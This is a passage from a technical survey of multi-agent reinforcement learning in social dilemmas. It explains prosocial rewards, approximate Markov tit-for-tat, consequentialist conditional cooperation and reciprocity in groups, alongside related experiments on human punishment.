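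Caring about the others does little in this game because extra effort is wasted unless everybody else also makes it. If the other four choose at random, raising your effort from 4 to 5 benefits the group only when all four have chosen 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds. A selfish player therefore gains on average only if A is above 1,296. At s = 0.5, the extra effort lowers the player's utility by 0.6 instead of 1, because the other four lose nothing, but A still has to be above about 778. Early in training, even prosocial agents therefore learn to make less effort. People also often fail to reach the best equilibrium in such games.

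### Games with many steps

Peysakhovich and Lerer next tested four Markov games in which hunting and foraging are policies rather than single actions. Three take place on a five-by-five grid, and convolutional neural networks learn to play them from images of the board.

*Markov Stag Hunt* has two plants and a stag. A plant is worth 1 point. An agent that steps on the stag alone loses g points, but if both agents step on it at the same time, each gains 5. The stag always moves towards the nearest agent, but it can't catch one that keeps moving away.

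Their *Harvest* is a different game from the apple-picking Harvest described earlier. Plants appear at random, start young, then mature and die. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point, while picking a mature one gives both agents 2 points. Both agents therefore score more if they both wait, but if only one waits, its partner may take the plant first.

In *Escalation*, one square is lit. If the agents step on it together, each gets 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. If one agent breaks the streak, the other loses points in proportion to the streak's length, and the game ends. Stopping together after any number of steps is an equilibrium, and each further step offers the same gain at a greater risk. *Escalation Pong* applies this idea to the Atari game. Both players get 1 point each time either hits the ball, and when one misses, the other loses points, with the loss growing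 with the length of the rally.

In all four games, higher risk led to less coordination, and prosocial preferences led to more. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and with the number of prosocial agents, because these games have many intermediate levels of cooperation. In Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, agents tended to cooperate either always or never. Prosocial preferences helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at very high risk.

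Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what the agents encounter while they still move at random. In Harvest, a random agent often comes across mature plants, especially if plants stay mature for long, so it easily learns that they are worth more. If one agent then learns to wait, more plants mature, and the other can learn to wait too.

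In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag follows the nearest agent, so the agent that first bumps into it is usually the one being chased. That agent loses points and learns to stay away, while its partner is elsewhere on the board and learns nothing. The chased agent learns to stay away even if it is prosocial, because its partner gained nothing from the encounter either. If both agents are prosocial, the one that isn't being chased also loses reward when the stag gores its partner, which gives it a reason to join the hunt. In another version the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt because they rarely stepped on it together by chance.

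The payoffs at the two equilibria are therefore not enough to predict what agents will learn. In Harvest, the share of a plant's life spent young can change without affecting the payoff at either equilibrium, but it affects a random agent's reward and so where learning begins.

Tang and colleagues later adapted two of these games and found that sharing rewards was not enough to get the best results. Their alternative, *reward randomisation*, trains many pairs of agents on versions of the game with randomly altered rewards. It then picks the pair that scores best under the original rewards and trains that pair further on them. In their version of Markov Stag Hunt, this method found a better strategy than training both agents on a shared reward.

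They also tested a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells and can eat each other. When being eaten carried a penalty, agents trained on their own rewards scored 1.1 on average, agents with a shared reward 3.8, and agents trained with reward randomisation 4.3. Without the penalty, the scores were 3.6, 4.6 and 8.9. In that setting, the eater gained points and the victim lost none, so the shared reward rose whenever one player ate the other. Agents with a shared reward learned a routine in which the smaller one waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it, and they almost never hunted together. These agents gave their partner's reward the same weight as their own (s = 0.5), but they learned a poor way of raising the total.

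### When caring about the partner backfires

Peysakhovich and Lerer name three situations in which a prosocial agent may do worse than a selfish one. The first is a game that isn't a Stag Hunt. If c is greater than h, the game may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish partner gains by exploiting an agent that cooperates unconditionally. For such games they recommend strategies that cooperate only if the partner does. A designer who doesn't know the game in advance can't be sure which kind it is, and a complex game can resemble a Stag Hunt in some parts and a Prisoner's Dilemma in others.

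A partner that doesn't adapt is a problem even in a true Stag Hunt. The theorem depends on the partner noticing that the agent hunts and learning to join in. If the partner always forages, the agent would do better to forage too. At h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, an agent with s = 0.5 eventually switches to foraging, because it values hunting alone at −0.5 and mutual foraging at 1. It loses reward only until it switches. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, however, it values hunting alone at 1.5 and mutual foraging at 1, so it keeps hunting forever, earning 0 while its partner earns 3. A weight of 0.5 guarantees success with a partner that learns in this game because the agent never stops hunting, but this also lets a partner that always forages take advantage of it.

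The third problem is noise. In many environments, an agent's actions have little effect on others' rewards, so adding those rewards to its own mostly adds noise. Suppose the agent's action doesn't affect its partner's reward, and the two rewards vary independently and by the same amount. Averaging them halves the action's measured effect but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only by a factor of about 1.4, so the agent needs twice as many samples to detect the effect.

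Wang and colleagues raise the more practical objection that somebody has to be able to make the agents prosocial. They leave the agents selfish and instead let them give each other some of their reward during training. A gift always leaves the giver with less, so in a one-shot game no agent gives anything at equilibrium, but early gifts can make hunting less risky. With gifts allowed, 19.0 percent of runs ended in mutual hunting at g = −10, where none had without them, and 21.4 percent did at g = −6. At g = −2 the share fell slightly, from 25.4 to 22.0 percent. The objection is weaker against Peysakhovich and Lerer's main proposal, which requires control over only one agent, though that agent still has to know what its partner earns.

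### Optimism and reward shaping

Before this work, researchers had tried to steer learners towards better equilibria by making them optimistic. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) models agents that forgive low rewards that a teammate's mismatched action may have caused, for example by judging an action by the best of several results. In the example with g = −2, an agent that keeps the best of three results hunts if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least 0.37. An agent with s = 0.5 has almost the same threshold, but the lenient agent doesn't need to know its partner's reward.

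A lenient agent can't easily tell whether a low reward came from its partner or from chance. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how random high rewards can mislead an agent that stays lenient into choosing a bad action. If the agent averages its results instead, it may again reject a good action because its partner hasn't yet learned to do its part.

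More recent work treats this optimism as a taste for risk. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put it on a mathematical footing for teams whose members all receive the same reward. Mohammadi and colleagues study coordination games in which players may receive different rewards. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

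where E is the average over what the opponent might do. A positive β gives more weight to high payoffs, β = 0 gives the ordinary average, and a negative β gives more weight to low payoffs. At g = −2, raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold for hunting from 0.75 to about 0.36. They prove that in a single large population with rare mistakes, sufficiently risk-seeking agents settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while risk-neutral ones favour the risk-dominant one.

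*Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023) uses a similar idea. Its agents learn the whole distribution of possible returns and receive a bonus for actions whose returns have a high upper end. They learned to coordinate in a repeated Stag Hunt and in versions of Markov Stag Hunt and Escalation. The bonus shrinks during training, so the agents end up maximising their ordinary reward.

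A habit of hunting stag remains risky however the agent learned it. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compares agents with different degrees of risk aversion in a multi-step Stag Hunt. The less risk-averse teams learned to hunt stag and earned about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. When the partner began to deviate from its learned policy, the stag hunters' returns dropped sharply, while the hare hunters' hardly changed.

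*Potential-based reward shaping* takes a different approach. The designer gives each state of the game a score, Φ, according to how promising it seems. An agent that moves from state x to state x′ receives an extra reward of

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x),

where γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Over a whole game these extra rewards cancel out, except for a term that depends on the starting state. They can guide the agent's exploration, but they don't change which policy is best against a given partner. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the single-agent guarantees to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) contains a proof that this kind of shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, and that any other kind may alter them.

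Shaping can therefore help two agents find mutual hunting if the designer knows the game well enough to identify promising states, but it can't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A prosociality weight requires less knowledge of the game and can change the equilibria, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma when both players are prosocial. In a Stag Hunt, mutual hunting gives both players their highest payoff, so it remains an equilibrium at any weight. If c is greater than m, a high enough weight stops mutual foraging from being an equilibrium.

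## How can an agent cooperate without being exploited by its partner?

An agent that puts a fixed weight on its partner's reward gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can give its partner a reason by cooperating only if the partner does. The best-known strategy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-tat was one of the simplest entries and won both.

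With the payoffs from the first section, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each over ten rounds. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects too. It ends with 9 points, one fewer than if it had defected from the start, and the defector ends with 14. The defector would have earned 30 by cooperating throughout, so anyone who knows they are playing against tit-for-tat does better to cooperate, at least until the last round.

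Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It is provokable, because it answers a defection at once, and forgiving, because it cooperates again as soon as the partner does. It is also simple enough for a partner to understand. But it handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they take turns exploiting each other from then on and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

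An agent can't directly use tit-for-tat in a Markov game, because there is no single move to copy. A player walking towards a coin may be about to take it or may just be passing, and the harm may only show many steps later. To use tit-for-tat, the agent needs a way to tell whether its partner is cooperating, and a whole policy to fall back on if the partner isn't.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

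Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution is *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), in which an agent switches between a selfish policy and a cooperative one. They train each policy in a separate run of self-play. Both agents learn from their own rewards in the selfish run and from the sum of the two rewards in the cooperative run.

It starts with the cooperative policy and watches what its partner does. When the partner takes an action that the cooperative policy would not have taken, the agent estimates how much the partner gains from it:

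gain = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the partner can expect if it takes action a in state s and both players cooperate from then on, and c is the cooperative action. The agent adds each gain to a running total, the partner's *debit*. If the partner takes one of the agent's coins in Coins, for example, the debit rises by the roughly 1 point the partner gained rather than the 2 points the agent lost, because the agent only needs to make the theft unprofitable.

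Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy for k steps. It chooses the smallest k for which the partner's expected loss, compared with continued cooperation, exceeds the debit multiplied by a punishment factor. For example, if the debit is 3 and the factor is 1.5, the loss must exceed 4.5. If each step of punishment lowers the partner's expected payoff by 0.5, nine steps would cause a loss of exactly 4.5, so k is 10. Afterwards the agent clears the debit and cooperates again.

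In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, this is close to tit-for-tat. Compared with mutual cooperation, the partner gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection. With a factor of 1.5, the agent responds to one defection by defecting for two rounds.

The threshold is there because the estimates are noisy. A partner whose network differs a little from the agent's will often choose a slightly different action, and small errors add up over hundreds of steps. If the threshold is too low, the agent punishes cooperators, and if it is too high, a partner can exploit the agent up to a certain amount without being punished.

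Estimating Q is the demanding part of the method. The agent can use a neural network that has learned Q, but such networks can be hard to train. It can also use *rollouts*, where it copies the current state into a simulator, plays the game onwards many times after each action, and averages the results. This requires a simulator and a lot of computation.

### What the theorem assumes

Lerer and Peysakhovich analyse a version of the strategy in which the agent knows the policies and their values exactly. They prove that a partner who cares enough about later rewards earns the most by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates and defecting while the agent punishes. Since the agent begins by cooperating, such a partner never has a reason to defect.

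The proof requires the selfish policies to form an equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperation. Otherwise the punishment might not hurt the partner, or the partner might find a better reply to it. The partner must also have no better option than selfish play during a punishment of limited length.

The theorem also depends on Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition of cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of the rewards. It assumes that these policies are interchangeable, so that players who each choose one independently still reach the largest total. Two people who walk towards each other in a corridor break this assumption, because they pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. An amTFT agent that had learned to keep left could treat a partner that keeps right as a defector, although both are trying to cooperate.

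The sum of rewards is a natural target in symmetric games like Coins, where both players can expect an equal share. In other games, maximizing the sum may leave one player with almost nothing. A partner with a different idea of fair cooperation would then punish the agent and be punished for behaviour it considers decent.

### Three measures of a strategy

Lerer and Peysakhovich use three measures to compare strategies. Let S₁(X, Y) be the average score of a player with strategy X whose partner plays Y, and let S₂(X, Y) be the partner's average score. C is the cooperative policy and D is the selfish one.

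- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), the score of a strategy that plays against itself.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D), the cost of using X instead of defecting when the partner defects. Zero means that the strategy loses nothing.
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D), the amount that a partner gains by cooperating with X instead of defecting. It should be positive.

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma above, tit-for-tat has a SelfMatch of 30, a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 16. A strategy that always cooperates has the same SelfMatch, but its Safety is −10 and its IncentC is −20.

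The table shows the results in Coins. The row for pure defection follows from the scores in the first section.

| Coins | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Pure defection | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Two amTFT agents keep most of the benefit of cooperation. They probably lose the other 5 points to false alarms, in which one agent punishes the other for a harmless action. Against a defector, an amTFT agent scores −14, compared with −56 for a pure cooperator. An amTFT agent's partner earns 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting, whereas a pure cooperator's partner earns 41 points less by cooperating.

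IncentC compares only two ready-made policies, so it can't show whether a partner would learn for itself that cooperating earns more reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins by fixing one player's strategy and training a selfish learner, rewarded only for its own score, against it. The learner took coins of both colours when its partner always cooperated or always defected, but learned to leave its partner's coins alone when the partner played amTFT. amTFT has this effect without using any information about how the partner learns, unlike learning rules designed to shape a partner's learning.

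Retraining did not work in Pong, the second game used to test amTFT. Self-play produces a selfish policy that does well against opponents like itself. But a learner that plays against one fixed network for long enough can find shots that the network never learned to return, which makes the punishment ineffective. The theorem assumes that the selfish policies are an equilibrium, but self-play with neural networks only approximates one.

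### Judging a partner by results

An amTFT agent has to see its partner's actions and work out their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, propose *consequentialist conditional cooperation* (CCC), which requires neither. A CCC agent tracks only its own reward and cooperates as long as it has earned about as much as it would with a cooperative partner.

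One example is a game called *Fishery*. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake, each on a five-by-five grid, and neither can see the other's side. Young fish appear at random on both sides and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so both agents do better if they let the young fish go.

If one fish appears on each side per round and nobody misses any, Fishery is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators each catch one mature fish per round, for 3 points. Two defectors each catch one young fish, for 1 point. A defector with a cooperative partner catches both kinds and gets 4 points, while the cooperator gets 0 because no fish reach it. The cooperator can count its catch even though it can't see why its side of the lake is empty.

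The CCC agent compares its average reward per step with a threshold:

T = (1 − λ)ρ_CC + λρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the average reward the agent would get if both players cooperated forever, and ρ_CD is what it would get if it cooperated and its partner defected. λ, which Peysakhovich and Lerer write as alpha, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how lenient the agent is. If the agent's actual average reward is above T, it plays its cooperative policy, and otherwise it plays the selfish one. In the simplified Fishery, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so with λ = 0.05 the threshold is 2.85.

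Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average reward below T, the partner's average ends up no higher than under constant mutual defection.

The first proof relies on random variation in rewards averaging out over time. With a cooperative partner, the agent's expected reward per step is above the threshold T, so it gradually builds up a surplus. Eventually the surplus is so large that a run of bad luck is very unlikely to use it up, and from then on the agent almost certainly keeps cooperating. The second, shorter proof covers the case where the agent's average reward stays below T. The agent then eventually plays its selfish policy all the time, and because that policy is part of an equilibrium, the partner can't do better than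 to defect as well.

The first guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't hurt itself by occasionally switching to the selfish policy while its partner cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer give an example in which cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, so an agent that keeps switching stays in the middle and earns nothing. They suggest two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so that the agent stays with each policy for longer.

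### How forgiving is the threshold?

A CCC agent returns to cooperation when its average recovers, and its partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". Suppose a partner in the simplified Fishery defects for the first ten rounds. The agent earns nothing in the first round and then defects too, so it has 9 points after ten rounds. If the partner now cooperates, the agent catches both kinds of fish and gets 4 points per round. Its average passes 2.85 after 17 of these rounds, in which the partner earns nothing.

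The agent is much more lenient towards a partner with a good record. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation its average is 3, and the partner can defect for 53 rounds in a row before the average falls below 2.85. An amTFT agent would respond much sooner, because it adds up the partner's gains from defecting and ignores past cooperation.

The second guarantee also allows a little cheating because it only covers partners that push the agent's average below T. A partner that defects slightly less often than once in 20 rounds stays within the limit and earns up to 3.05 points per round instead of 3. A smaller λ reduces this profit but makes false alarms more likely in games of limited length.

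Neither guarantee protects the agent from a partner that wants to hurt it. A partner that tries to maximize its own long-run reward leaves the agent with at least the reward of mutual defection, but one that gives up reward to hurt the agent can push the agent's reward below that level. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave such opponents to future work.

Both guarantees assume that the game is *reward-ergodic*, meaning that for any pair of policies, each player's average reward settles at a fixed value that does not depend on where the game started. Fishery meets this condition because new fish keep coming whatever happened before. The apple-picking game Harvest does not meet it if play continues without a reset, because a stripped patch never grows back. A CCC agent might earn little there because of damage done at the beginning, perhaps by its own random moves, and would attribute the low reward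 to its current partner.

Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest a way round one form of this problem, in which a lasting but unknown condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor. The agent can look at the inequality between the two players' rewards instead of its own total. In a bad year for fish, for example, both players catch little, but a large difference between their catches would still point to a defector. The agent then has to know its partner's rewards during play, which the original version does not require.

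### Setting the threshold in a finite game

Real games end, and an average over a few hundred steps can be low for innocent reasons. The partner's cooperative policy may differ from the agent's, the game may have started in an unfavourable state, or there may have been few fish. The agent therefore calculates a new threshold at every step by simulation. It runs one batch of games in which both players cooperate and another in which it cooperates with a defector, 32 of each in the experiments. At step t, the threshold for its total reward so far is

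T(t) = (1 − λ) × (a low percentile of its totals with a cooperator) + λ × (its average total with a defector).

With the tenth percentile as the threshold, a cooperative partner risks triggering the selfish policy only if it is unluckier than nine out of ten simulated cooperators. In an example from Fishery with this percentile and λ = 0.05, the totals of agents with cooperative partners stayed mostly above the threshold, while those of agents with selfish partners were soon mostly below it.

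In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that actor-critic methods failed to produce cooperative policies, while a plain policy gradient succeeded. They suspect that actor-critic methods failed because their value function depends only on the agent's current view. An agent that has just eaten a young fish may see the same stretch of water as one that has let a young fish swim away, so the value function can't distinguish the two situations, even though the second is worth more to the pair.

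They trained 50 pairs of agents and then matched CCC agents with partners they had never trained with. The CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. In a tournament of 1,000-step games, CCC agents also did well with each other, and their partners earned more by cooperating than by defecting. An amTFT agent could not have started its calculation in this game because it would not have seen what its partner did.

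### Pong with and without luck

CCC also works when everything is visible, so it can be compared directly with amTFT. In the *Pong Player's Dilemma*, a version of the Atari game, a player that scores a point gets 1 and the other player loses 2. Each point therefore lowers the joint score by 1, and the two players do best together by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. Peysakhovich and Lerer used 18 pairs of agents from the earlier work on amTFT. The cooperative agents had learned to return the ball gently, while the selfish ones tried to win every point.

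They then made a risky version. The scorer still gets 1 point, but the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2 points, so they used the same trained policies for both versions.

| | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pong Player's Dilemma** | | | |
| Pure cooperation | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pure defection | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
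| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| **Risky version** | | | |
| Pure cooperation | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Pure defection | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the standard game, CCC does slightly better than amTFT on all three measures and needs much less computation, because it doesn't have to estimate the consequences of each of its partner's actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer found similar results in Coins, using a larger board than before.

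In the risky version, CCC loses much of its protection against exploitation. A defector scores about 12 points against a pure cooperator in a game of 1,000 steps. Each point has a 10 percent chance of reducing the cooperator's reward, so the chance that none of the 12 does is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28 percent. In such a game the cooperator cannot tell from its reward that its partner is defecting, and in many others it can tell only late. A CCC agent therefore keeps cooperating for too long, and its partner earns 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating.

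An amTFT agent does not have to wait for the losses, because it adds up what its partner can expect to gain from each action. It remains safe in the risky game, but its SelfMatch falls to −3.6, more than halfway from the score of two cooperators to that of two defectors. Two CCC agents score −0.2. In a short game where luck matters, amTFT is therefore the better choice against likely defectors, while CCC works better with other CCC agents. A longer game would help CCC, since it would have more time to detect a defector from its average reward.

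### Intentions and outcomes

Peysakhovich and Lerer call amTFT intention-based and CCC outcome-based, but "intention" has a narrow meaning here. An amTFT agent calculates the expected consequences of its partner's action at the time the partner takes it, but does not take into account why the partner took it. If the partner takes the agent's coin by mistake, the partner's debit rises just as it would after a deliberate theft. Rabin's model, by contrast, includes the player's beliefs.

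In most experiments on people, intentions and outcomes match because players get the division they choose. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) used dice to separate the two in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*.

In their game, one player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The first die gave the roller everything on four of its six faces, the second was most likely to split the money equally, and the third was most likely to give everything to the other player. The choice of die showed which division the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three results, so the roller might not get that division.

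The second player could then add up to $9 to the roller's earnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost to themselves. They chose a response to each of the nine combinations of die and result before they knew which had occurred. The experimenters carried out the response in only one game out of ten, so that rollers had little reason to be fair just to avoid losing money.

The 30 people in the second role responded more to outcomes than to intentions. They gave the roller $4.29 less after a selfish result than after an equal one, but only $1.47 less when the roller had chosen the selfish die over the fair one. Five people always gave the full $9. Of the other 25, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and nobody responded to the choice alone.

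Dislike of inequality explains only part of this. In another version by Cushman and colleagues, the roller had to use a single die with equal chances of all three results. People still gave less after a selfish result than after an equal one, but the difference was $2.17, about half as large. The rest of the effect appeared only when the roller had some control over the result, which means people held rollers responsible for bad luck if they had chosen the die.

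A person who responds like this makes the same error as a CCC agent in risky Pong, which can punish a cooperative partner after bad luck and overlook a defector after good luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite the experiment as evidence that people use social habits that work in many situations instead of finding the best response in each one. They conclude that agents will have to combine both kinds of information. Such an agent might use amTFT's estimates where it can see what its partner does and its own reward where it can't.

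Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, suggest that punishing bad outcomes could be useful because people may not know they are harming someone, and a penalty can teach them to act differently even if they meant well. If so, outcomes should matter less when people decide whether to keep a partner, because a partner's intentions are the better guide to future behaviour.

A simpler game tested this. The roller chose either a selfish or a fair die to divide $4. Of the 31 responders who could then add or subtract up to $2, 14 took the choice of die into account and 14 took the result into account. Another 31 could instead stay with the roller for a second round or switch to someone else, and 24 of them took the choice of die into account, while only eight did so for the result.

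The teaching explanation does not fit the experiment perfectly. A roller who had chosen the fair die had nothing to learn, and responders who could punish did not expect to play with the same roller again. Martin and Cushman suggest that people generally punish bad results out of habit, even where doing so serves no purpose. They also cite a study of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random errors, in which people responded mainly to intentions. That game is closer to Coins or Pong than the dice games are, so the dice results alone are weak support for building agents that judge by outcomes.

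The threat of losing a partner also seems to have made the rollers fairer. Of the 27 who knew that their partner could leave, 14 chose the fair die, compared with five of the 28 who faced only a small chance of a fine. Agents that use amTFT or CCC can't leave, and can respond to a defector only by stopping cooperation. This affects only the defector when there are two players, but in a larger group it also hurts everyone who has been cooperating.

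## Does reciprocity work in groups and across many games?

Suppose students play the Zurich public goods game repeatedly, and one member of a group of four never contributes. The others can punish this free rider only by contributing less themselves. Each token invested pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so a student who withholds 10 tokens costs the free rider and the two other cooperators 4 tokens each. Two thirds of this loss falls on cooperators, and in a group of ten it would be eight ninths. If the cooperators respond in kind, contributions fall further. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* gives this as the reason two people can sustain cooperation by reciprocity, while cooperation declines over time in groups of three or more.

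Punishment of this kind also gets slower as groups grow. *Proportional tit-for-tat* cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. With one free rider, a group of four loses a third of its remaining cooperation each round, as in the earlier Zurich example, but a group of ten loses only a ninth, so the free rider profits for longer. Proportional tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy, and in the simulations of *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, the success of these strategies depended critically on group size.

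People do better when they can treat members of the group separately. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had groups averaging 39 people play a public goods game. After each round, everyone also played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their two neighbours on a circle. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected on them.

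Agents in Cleanup or Harvest have no such side game, and they first have to work out who is responsible. An agent that judges by its own reward, as in CCC, can't tell which of four partners caused a poor harvest. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) restricts its method to two players because an agent then has only one partner who could have defected and whom it could punish.

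Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, offer a way to assign blame to individual agents. Their agent keeps a separate balance for each other agent. To judge another agent's latest action, it compares the return it now expects with the return it would expect if that agent had acted as it usually does and everyone else's actions had stayed the same. It adds the difference to the balance and subtracts its own effect on the other agent. It then gets extra reward for helping agents with a positive balance and for harming those with a negative one. The agent has to see everyone's actions and rewards, and Zhou and colleagues tested the method only with pairs. Even if an agent kept perfect balances, it could not punish just one other agent in Cleanup by refusing to clean the river, because that harms everybody.

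It can also be unclear what returning a favour means. In Cleanup, the best outcome has some agents cleaning while others eat, so an agent that copied its partners could leave the field unharvested or the river dirty. In other games, an agent may have no way to help the one that helped it.

### Matching how nice others are

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, let agents learn to reciprocate while they play, with no ready-made cooperative and selfish policies. They train one *innovator*, which is a selfish learner, alongside one or more *imitators*. An imitator receives the ordinary reward of the game plus a scaled version of

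−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N measures how nice each agent has been recently. The penalty is zero when the two are equally nice. An action's weight in N shrinks by 5 percent per step, so it halves in about 14 steps. This lets the imitator respond within an episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and also forgive.

In one version, the researchers define niceness by hand. In Coins, an agent loses a point of niceness for each coin it takes from the other player. In Cleanup, it gains a point each time it removes waste. In Harvest, taking an apple earns more niceness when other apples are nearby, because it does less harm to regrowth.

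The other version learns a *niceness network*, which scores an action by the innovator as

niceness = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Both terms estimate the imitator's future reward. V(s) is the estimate before the innovator acts in state s, and Q(s, a) is the estimate once the innovator has chosen action a. In Coins, the trained network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin and scores near zero to everything else. The real loss is 2 points, but the network also gave negative scores to moves towards such a coin, so those scores probably already included part of the harm.

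The imitator applies the same network to its own actions to measure its own niceness. This works only if the two agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs, which rules out asymmetric games. The network is also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes, so Eccles and colleagues penalise the imitator for straying from the innovator's policy. In Cleanup, this penalty alone produced no more cooperation than selfish training, and niceness matching alone worked only in some runs.

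With both parts, one innovator and four imitators did much better in Cleanup than five selfish learners. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish learners collected their apples on average a tenth of the way into the episode, whereas at an even pace the average would be halfway. Groups with imitators also depleted the apples early in training but then recovered, faster with the hand-written measure than with the network.

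Eccles and colleagues checked whether the imitators were responding to the innovator by training a separate model to predict the agents' actions in Cleanup. The strength of the connections inside this model indicates how much one agent influences another. It was 0.97 from the innovator to imitators that used the hand-written measure, but only 0.35 to imitators that used the network, compared with 0.27 between selfish learners.

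The innovator had not become prosocial. When several copies of a trained innovator continued learning together without imitators, their contributions and collective return quickly fell.

Having only one selfish agent also makes it easier to aim reciprocity at the right agent. If the innovator stops cleaning, all four imitators have a reason to stop, so the innovator bears the full effect of its choice. If there were two innovators and only one cleaned, an imitator that copied the other would harm the one that cleaned. Eccles and colleagues did not test this case.

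In Coins, amTFT still cooperates better than either kind of imitator. Eccles and colleagues think a switch between two very different policies gives the partner a clearer signal than a gradual change in niceness. But amTFT needs a known cooperative policy, and Cleanup has no single one, because many combinations of cleaners and eaters give the largest total reward.

### When help has to travel in a circle

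Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. In *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022) call this a *circular* dilemma if helping always lowers the helper's payoff but raises the receiver's by more. An ordinary tit-for-tat player fails here because A helps B, gets nothing back from B, and stops.

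The test game, *Collect*, puts four agents in separate rooms where coloured coins appear. An agent gains 2 points when anyone collects a coin of its colour, and loses 1 point when it collects a coin of another colour. In the circular version, each room contains only coins of the next agent's colour. A selfish agent collects none of them, but if all four agents cooperate by collecting one coin each, every agent gains a net 1 point.

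In *Graph-based tit-for-tat*, an agent keeps two maps, one of who could help whom and one of who is currently helping whom. It estimates the second by checking whether each agent's last action fits helping a particular other agent better than it fits acting selfishly. The agent then looks for loops through which its help could return to it, and helps the next agent on the loop. For example, if A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A, then A repays C's help by helping B.

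The amount of help follows a graded form of tit-for-tat:

new level = 0.6 × own last level + 0.4 × [r + (1 − r) × level received],

where r is a generosity term that makes the agent offer a little more than it gets. With r fixed at 0.3, an agent that receives nothing settles at a level of 0.3 and goes on giving forever. Le Gléau and colleagues therefore lower r when the agent gives more than it receives. In the circular game this removed the loss to defectors but reduced the group's total from 64.5 to 61.3 points per 100 steps. Occasional random returns to generosity raised it to 64.9, though they made almost no difference in a version with two separate pairs.

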